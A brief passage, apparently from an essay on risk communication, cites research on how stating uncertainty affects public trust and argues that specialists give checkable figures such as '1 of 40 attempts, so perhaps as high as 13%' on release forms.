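Experts may also worry that admitting doubt will make people stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports that, among members of the public, giving a range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Executives reading a release form may react differently. Still, "1 of 40 attempts, so perhaps as high as 13%" is clearer than "cleared, with some uncertainty", and it commits the specialist to a figure that a colleague can check.
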